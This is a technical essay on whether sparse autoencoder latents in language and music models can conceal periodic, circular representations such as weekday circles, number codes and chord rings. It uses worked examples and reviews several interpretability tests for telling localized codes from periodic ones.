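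On a full SAE with 32,768 latents, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise measurements in scientific text are. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead builds groups into the dictionary from the start, and compares how single latents and groups of latents represent the months.

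### When separate latents are the right description

Splitting a circle into pieces distorts it only if the model treats the circle as continuous. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral does. Adding "very early" or "very late" to a weekday shifted its vector toward the previous or next day, respectively.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this further, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the weekday vector around the circle in equal increments at layer 2 and measured how much the later activations and the output changed. The changes were small near each of the seven days and large in between, so the model's response rose in steps. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother response.

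They also found that the model makes little use of the positions between days on the circle. Clock times shifted the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the vectors about as much as clock times did. In prompts that asked for an hour, moving the weekday along the circle hardly changed the predicted time. The prediction changed by one to two hours when the weekday was moved along the difference between early and late times, in a direction outside the plane of the circle.

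For weekdays, seven latents may be an accurate description of seven states that happen to be arranged in a circle. The character count is different because its 150 values share ten overlapping latents and the boundary heads depend on smooth shifts along the curve. Last digits are more like weekdays, since they occupy only ten points on the circle. But a model that adds by rotation uses the circular arrangement of those points, which ten separate latents do not show.

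### Rings of latents in music models

One can recover the arrangement given an operation that moves each value to the next. In music, transposition is such an operation. Raising a C major chord by a semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, turns it into C sharp major, and twelve such steps bring it back to C major, an octave higher.

In *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) used this to order the latents of SAEs for two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They took three versions of every recording, each a semitone higher than the last, and trained a separate SAE for each version. At every moment, all three SAEs had to activate latents with the same numbers. If latent 500 stands for C major in one SAE, training therefore encourages latent 500 to stand for C sharp major in the SAE for the next version up.

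To find the successor of latent 500 within a single SAE, Lin and Xia looked for the latent whose decoder direction best matched that of latent 500 in the SAE for the higher version. Repeating this step produces a chain of latents, which sometimes closes into a ring. In both models, they found rings of twelve latents for the major chords and for the minor chords. A person who has identified one chord in a ring can name the other eleven from their order.

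The rings are accurate enough to identify chords. In a collection of Chinese pop songs, with the chord boundaries given, the root read from the MuQ rings was correct for 85.3% of the music by duration, compared with 84.2% for a linear probe trained on labelled chords. The probe was somewhat better at identifying both the root and whether the chord was major or minor, at 81.5% against 79.0%.

MuQ also had a ring that responds to a chord's role in its key. One of the ring's latents is active on chords built on E flat in B flat major, where E flat is the fourth note of the scale, and its neighbours respond to chords built on the fourth note in other keys. Lin and Xia found no such ring in MusicFM, and no rings for the first or fifth note of the scale in either model. Linear probes could still detect both notes to some degree, and Lin and Xia suggest that the probes may have assembled this information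 from chord features. A missing ring is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

Lin and Xia acknowledge that the number twelve comes partly from their method, because they shifted the recordings by a twelfth of an octave. The rings also do not show that the chord vectors lie on a circle, because twelve mutually perpendicular directions, one per chord, would form the same ring if transposition moved each to the next.

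## Can localized latents hide a periodic mechanism?

Yes. A latent can respond to a single number even if the vectors it reads contain nothing but repeating signals. Take again the two circles of equal strength for the numbers 0 to 99, with periods 10 and 100, and suppose that the encoder of one latent points exactly at the vector for 37. Its score for a number n is then the similarity kernel:

cos(2π(n − 37)/10) + cos(2π(n − 37)/100)

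The table shows this score and the latent's activation with two different encoder thresholds.

| Number | Score | Activation with threshold 1.7 | Activation with threshold 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 2.000 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 27 and 47 | 1.809 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 36 and 38 | 1.807 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 28 and 46 | 1.653 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 57 | 1.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 and 42 | −0.049 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, the tuning curve has three bumps spaced ten apart, which reveals the period. With the higher threshold, it has a single spike at 37, and anyone who saw only this curve would call the latent localized. The model's vectors are the same in both cases, and only the SAE's threshold differs.

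A threshold of 1.81 leaves almost no room for noise, because 27 and 47 score only 0.001 less. A threshold of 1.9 would leave a margin of about 0.1 on either side. If the noise sometimes exceeds this margin, the latent misfires at 27 and 47 about as often as at 36 and 38. These misfires are a clue to the period, as are GPT-J's errors of exactly 10.

SAE training may well produce such latents. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes data built from sets of features, where features in the same set tend to exclude one another, as last digits do. The SAEs learned combinations of features instead of the features themselves, whatever the learning rate or sparsity setting. A latent for 37 is such a combination because it joins a last digit to a position on the long circle. The toy models had only two hidden dimensions, so they show that this can happen but not how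 common it is. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that an SAE's built-in assumptions limit which concepts it can detect.

### Looking below the threshold

The simplest test is to plot the tuning curve over a wider range. On the numbers 0 to 299, the latent fires at three numbers, spaced 100 apart. But a third circle, with period 1000, would hide this repetition too. The latent would then score 3 at 37 and 2.809 at 137, so a threshold between those scores would again leave a single spike.

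Plotting the score before the threshold is more informative. The score is 2 at 37, 1.81 at 47, 1.31 at 57, 0.69 at 67 and 0.19 at 77, with a dip between each pair of neighboring peaks. In a real model, the score also depends on everything else in the vector, so a weak periodic pattern may show up only when the score is averaged over many contexts.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use scores below the threshold to study why latents stop activating when an adjective precedes a noun. They interpret a score near zero as weak alignment and a strongly negative score as suppression. On the two circles, however, latent 37 scores −1.95 at 82 without any suppression, because 82 lies almost opposite 37 on both circles.

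### Directions and spectra

A threshold hides the period in the tuning curve but not in the decoder directions. If each of the 100 latents has a decoder that points in the direction that represents its own number, the similarity between decoders follows the kernel, so it is 0.90 between 37 and 47 but −0.02 between 37 and 42.

This test works less well if the SAE spreads the number over several latents. Suppose a last-digit latent is also active at 37 and supplies the whole period-10 part of the vector. The decoder of latent 37 then needs to add only the period-100 part, and its similarity with the other number latents falls smoothly with distance. The period shows up in the last-digit latent instead, so one has to examine both. Ringing also complicates the test because it makes decoder similarities rise again at a distance. In the earlier example of a bell curve squeezed into five dimensions,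 though, they rose to only 0.16, far below 0.90.

Looking at which latents fire together is no substitute. With the higher threshold, no two number latents are active at once, so this measure treats the pair 37 and 47 the same as the pair 37 and 42. A researcher who worked on the weekday circles reported, in a comment on a LessWrong post about feature geometry, that clustering by decoder similarity found interesting groups, while a measure of joint firing did not. Bhalla and colleagues found the reverse for colours, weekdays and temperature. Which measure works probably depends on how the SAE has divided the manifold.

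The activations alone don't show which frequencies the reconstruction contains, because a single spike contains every frequency in equal strength. Multiplying the activations by the decoders and summing the results leaves only frequencies 1 and 10.

But the SAE may fail to reconstruct a weak period at all. In GPT-J's number vectors, a part with very little variance can matter for addition, so an SAE could miss it and still have a very small reconstruction error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a case in which removing SAE errors from a circuit model severely disrupted it. It is therefore essential to compare against the spectrum of the original vectors.

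### Deleting one period

With a threshold of 1.81, deleting one of the circles is a weak test of whether the latents depend on its period. Deleting either circle lowers the highest possible score to 1, so no latent activates, but deleting any other half of the signal could do the same.

A TopK encoder that keeps one latent gives a clearer result because it has no fixed threshold. Without the period-100 circle, 37 has the same representation as 7, 17, 27 and the other numbers ending in 7, so their ten latents tie and the localized latents become last-digit latents. Without the period-10 circle, the encoder still selects latent 37 at 37, but by a margin of only 0.002. On noiseless data, that latent's tuning curve would not change, so one could wrongly conclude that the short period does not matter.

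One could also train a new SAE after the deletion. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) for latents that fire on a large share of tokens. These latents tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions, like the axis latents of a circle. After they removed the directions that these latents reconstruct, retrained SAEs developed fewer latents of this kind, which suggests that the latents reflect something in the residual stream itself. In the example with two circles, an SAE retrained without the long circle could still learn latents for last digits but not for single numbers.

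Deletion can also fail because the model has spare periods. Removing any one frequency barely hurt the performance of Rangamani's recurrent network for modular addition. Networks from other training runs used six to eight frequencies, so deleting one at a time could make each look unnecessary.

### Turning one circle

The most direct test changes one period and leaves the other alone. Start with the vector for 37 and turn the period-10 circle by three steps, or 108 degrees. The vector now has the short phase of a number ending in 0 and the long phase of 37. The scores for four latents are:

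| Latent | Period-10 part | Period-100 part | Score | Activation with threshold 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | −0.309 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0 |
| 39 | 0.809 | 0.992 | 1.801 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.982 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 1.905 | 0.09 |

Latent 37 turns off, latent 40 turns on and latent 30 is weakly active. No number from 0 to 99 activates latents 30 and 40 together. The sum of their decoders, weighted by their activations, gives a last digit of 0 and a position of about 36.5 on the long circle, so the pair preserves the mismatch between the phases fairly well.

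The same intervention does very little to a smooth localized code. With bell-shaped tuning of width 5 on a ring of 100 positions, the waves of period 10 make up 0.18% of the vector's squared length. Turning these waves by 108 degrees changes the vector's similarity to any position by less than 0.003, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Position 37 remains the best match even with a width of 2.

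A TopK encoder that keeps one latent would activate only latent 40 and miss the pair that indicates two circles. The clarity of this evidence also depends on the size of the turn. After five steps, latents 32 and 42 are equally active, which is an even clearer sign of two circles but gives no definite prediction for the model's answer.

Applying the test to a real model requires first finding the right plane. Engels and colleagues found it for Mistral's single weekday circle, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* found planes for several periods in Llama, where the new signals had to be far stronger than the originals. Signals that strong may make the model respond in ways it never does on ordinary text.

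Even a successful test shows only that the code is periodic, not how the model computes with it. Suppose the next step adds 5. A model that turns both circles by five steps produces a vector that matches 45 best and 35 second best. A lookup table that maps 40 to 45 and 30 to 35 gives the same answers in the same order. Telling these methods apart requires examining the weights or neurons that carry out the addition.

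### Are the latents an adequate description?

Gurnee and colleagues consider latents and curves both valid descriptions of the same thing. The ten latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku fully specify the character count, apart from reconstruction error, and one can describe a boundary head by how strongly it connects each count latent to each line-width latent. In one case, the head most strongly connected a latent for a current count of 35 to 50 characters with one for a previous line of 40 to 60. In terms of curves, the head shifts one curve along another.

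They acknowledge that the description in terms of latents adds complexity, which they call a complexity tax. The example with two circles gives a rough estimate of its size. To add two numbers modulo 100 using single-number latents, a later layer needs a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs. Using the circles, it needs eight products, four per circle. Every entry in the table is correct, but the table does not show why 37 + 5 and 47 + 5 have the same last digit.

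The latents are still useful for finding the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know to distinguish the character count from the line width. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for. After finding one boundary head, they used the geometric description to predict that the model must have others. But constructing that description took a lot of work, and they do not offer a general method for doing so.

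Mendel (2024) is more critical in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If this account were complete, the exact directions would not matter. Mendel proposes testing this by giving someone a description of each feature and when it is active, then seeing whether they can build an activation space that works equally well. These descriptions would omit, among other things, the order of the weekdays around their circle.

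The two-circle code supports this argument. Replacing its 100 decoder directions with mutually perpendicular ones leaves every latent's tuning curve unchanged but lowers the similarity between 37 and 47 from 0.90 to zero. A linear readout of the last digit fitted on the numbers 0 to 49 also works on 50 to 99 in the original code, but not after the replacement, because fitting it on 37 no longer helps with 87.

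Bolik and colleagues may have run into a milder form of this problem. They compared words by how much their sets of active latents overlapped, mainly in the small open model Gemma 3 270M. This measure matched human categories slightly less well than similarity between the model's vectors did. Overlap ignores the decoder directions, so with the single-number latents, 37 and 47 would have no overlap.

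Mendel considers it cheating to supply the decoder directions along with the list, because a large matrix that nobody understands explains no more than the model's weights do. One comment on the post objects that the pairwise similarities between features already determine their arrangement, up to an overall rotation. In the two-circle code, the table of similarities between the 100 decoders has only four nonzero eigenvalues, which belong to the waves of frequencies 1 and 10. A Fourier transform would reveal both circles. PCA alone might not separate them, because the four eigenvalues are equal and any mixture of the waves fits equally well.

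The same comment considers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a feature's total overlap with all the others matters, but not which features it overlaps with. The example contradicts this version too. Shuffling the 100 numbers among the 100 points leaves every latent's total overlap unchanged, but afterwards no rotation adds 3 to every number.

A list of labelled latents is therefore an inadequate description of this code. The complete SAE, with its encoder and decoder, is accurate but cumbersome, and we can even use it to predict that turning one circle will activate latents 40 and 30. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that if an SAE reconstructs the activations well, it must have preserved their geometry, so the question is whether it has organised that geometry in a useful way.

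Another commenter questions what an SAE could find in the pizza algorithm for modular addition. In this algorithm, each neuron contributes one narrow strip to an area under a curve, and the total gives the cosine of the summed angle. With eight neurons and evenly spaced phases, the total follows the cosine to within 4%. An SAE trained on these neurons could probably find latents for particular sums, and they would correctly describe what the activity contains. But the calculation depends on how the phases are spaced across all the neurons, which no single latent represents. This is a stronger objection to latents than the weekday circle because it concerns the computation as well as the representation.

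An SAE with good reconstruction can also misrepresent how the model responds to small changes. In the example, a TopK SAE with one active latent reconstructs all 100 numbers exactly. But if one gradually turns the period-10 circle from 37 toward 38, the real vector moves smoothly, while the reconstruction stays at 37 for about 18 degrees, half a step, and then jumps to 38.

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked for a similar mismatch in transcoders for open language models by comparing how the outputs of a transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in the input. The two agreed mainly for latents that closely match a neuron, which were also the latents most likely to reappear when training started from a different point. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, roughly 9,800 had a close match in another training run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. The remaining latents can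 represent real concepts, but they are weaker evidence about how the MLP computes its output.

### Seeing a period that is not there

The opposite mistake is to infer a periodic mechanism from a localized code or from structure that the model does not use. A sum of waves can represent any set of bumps, and PCA can produce phantom oscillations. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) found four directions in GPT-2 small that depend almost entirely on a token's position in the text. One marks the first token. The other three, one that grows steadily with position and two that are sinusoidal, together trace a helix. The helix alone is consistent with either a periodic code or a smooth code of single bumps.

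A real period in the activations may also have no function. Fu and colleagues found spectral peaks in a network even though no linear probe could read the last digit from it. Mendel warns that an overly powerful method, such as a very nonlinear probe, can find structure in the data that the model cannot use, and recommends searching only for structure that the model's own operations could use. A Fourier feature easily passes this check, but that does not show that any layer uses it.

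Researchers may also find circles because they look for them. Mendel raises this concern about the weekday and month circles, because two-dimensional shapes are the easiest to see and earlier work on modular addition had led people to expect circles. The researcher behind those circles commented that, of about 2,000 clusters of latents in Mistral 7B, only those for weekdays and months looked clearly interesting, so the method does not turn everything into a circle. But the researchers judged the clusters by looking at two-dimensional projections, which could easily have hidden more complicated shapes. Another commenter thinks circles should turn up often because they are the natural way to represent modular addition.

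Interventions are the best way to avoid this mistake. If the code uses a period of 10, rotating the activations around that circle should change the last digit of the model's answer but not its approximate size. If the answer stays the same, the period may be unused, or other periods may carry the same information. Rotating all the related circles together, for example periods 2, 5 and 10, can distinguish these cases. If the answer still does not change, the model probably does not use them at that point.

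### What is missing: an SAE on a known circuit

The cleanest way to measure both mistakes would be to train an SAE on a network whose mechanism researchers already understand. Mendel suggested such experiments in 2024, and small transformers trained on modular addition are an obvious choice. Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv and the web turned up no study of an SAE or transcoder trained on a network with a known modular addition circuit.

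In the closest experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers on addition modulo 113 and compared PCA with their own method, LIB, which rotates and rescales the activations and drops directions that do not affect the next layer. Both methods use at most one direction per dimension and allow positive and negative values, so they can represent a circle without dividing it into tiles. The experiment did not test an SAE, so it cannot show whether one would divide the circle.

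Even so, neither method recovered the known frequencies cleanly. The researchers examined the ten leading directions at each of three points in each network, 30 in total. Between 13 and 18 of these had more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency with LIB, and between 5 and 18 did with PCA. Some mixing of frequencies is harmless in the later layers, where the network no longer needs to keep them apart. An automatic grouping mostly separated the main frequencies in the simplest of the five networks but was less successful in the others.

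LIB was better than PCA at leaving out unused structure. Across the five networks, PCA kept about 14 middle-layer directions that seemed to have no effect on the output, compared with 3 for LIB. So even in a network with a periodic mechanism, variance alone is an unreliable guide to what the network uses.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) also treats the Fourier features of modular addition networks as a known answer. It compares them with the main patterns in a table of how similarly the network's outputs for each pair of inputs respond to small changes in its weights. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs*, a post on the same problem, calls for a definition of features that depends on the weights and does not require the full dataset. The frequencies in modular addition nearly meet this standard, since they are visible in the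 embeddings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to work on the related question of what a learned concept is in algebraic terms.

The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies. Suppose that its circles for the sum have equal strength and that an SAE latent points at the vector for 37. The latent scores 5 at 37 and at most 2.59 at any other number. With any threshold between these values, the latent fires only at 37, so hiding the periodic mechanism is much easier here than with periods 10 and 100.

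Some of the tests would fail on this latent. With a threshold of 3.5, it would still fire only at 37 if any one frequency were deleted, although its activation would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Clustering by decoder similarity would also fail, because no two decoders reach the threshold of 0.7 that separated the two circles in the earlier example. The decoders for 37 and 38 have a similarity of −0.39, and the best matches for 37 are 21 and 53, at 0.52, which looks like no pattern. But a Fourier transform of the decoder similarities, with the latents in numerical order, shows all five frequencies.
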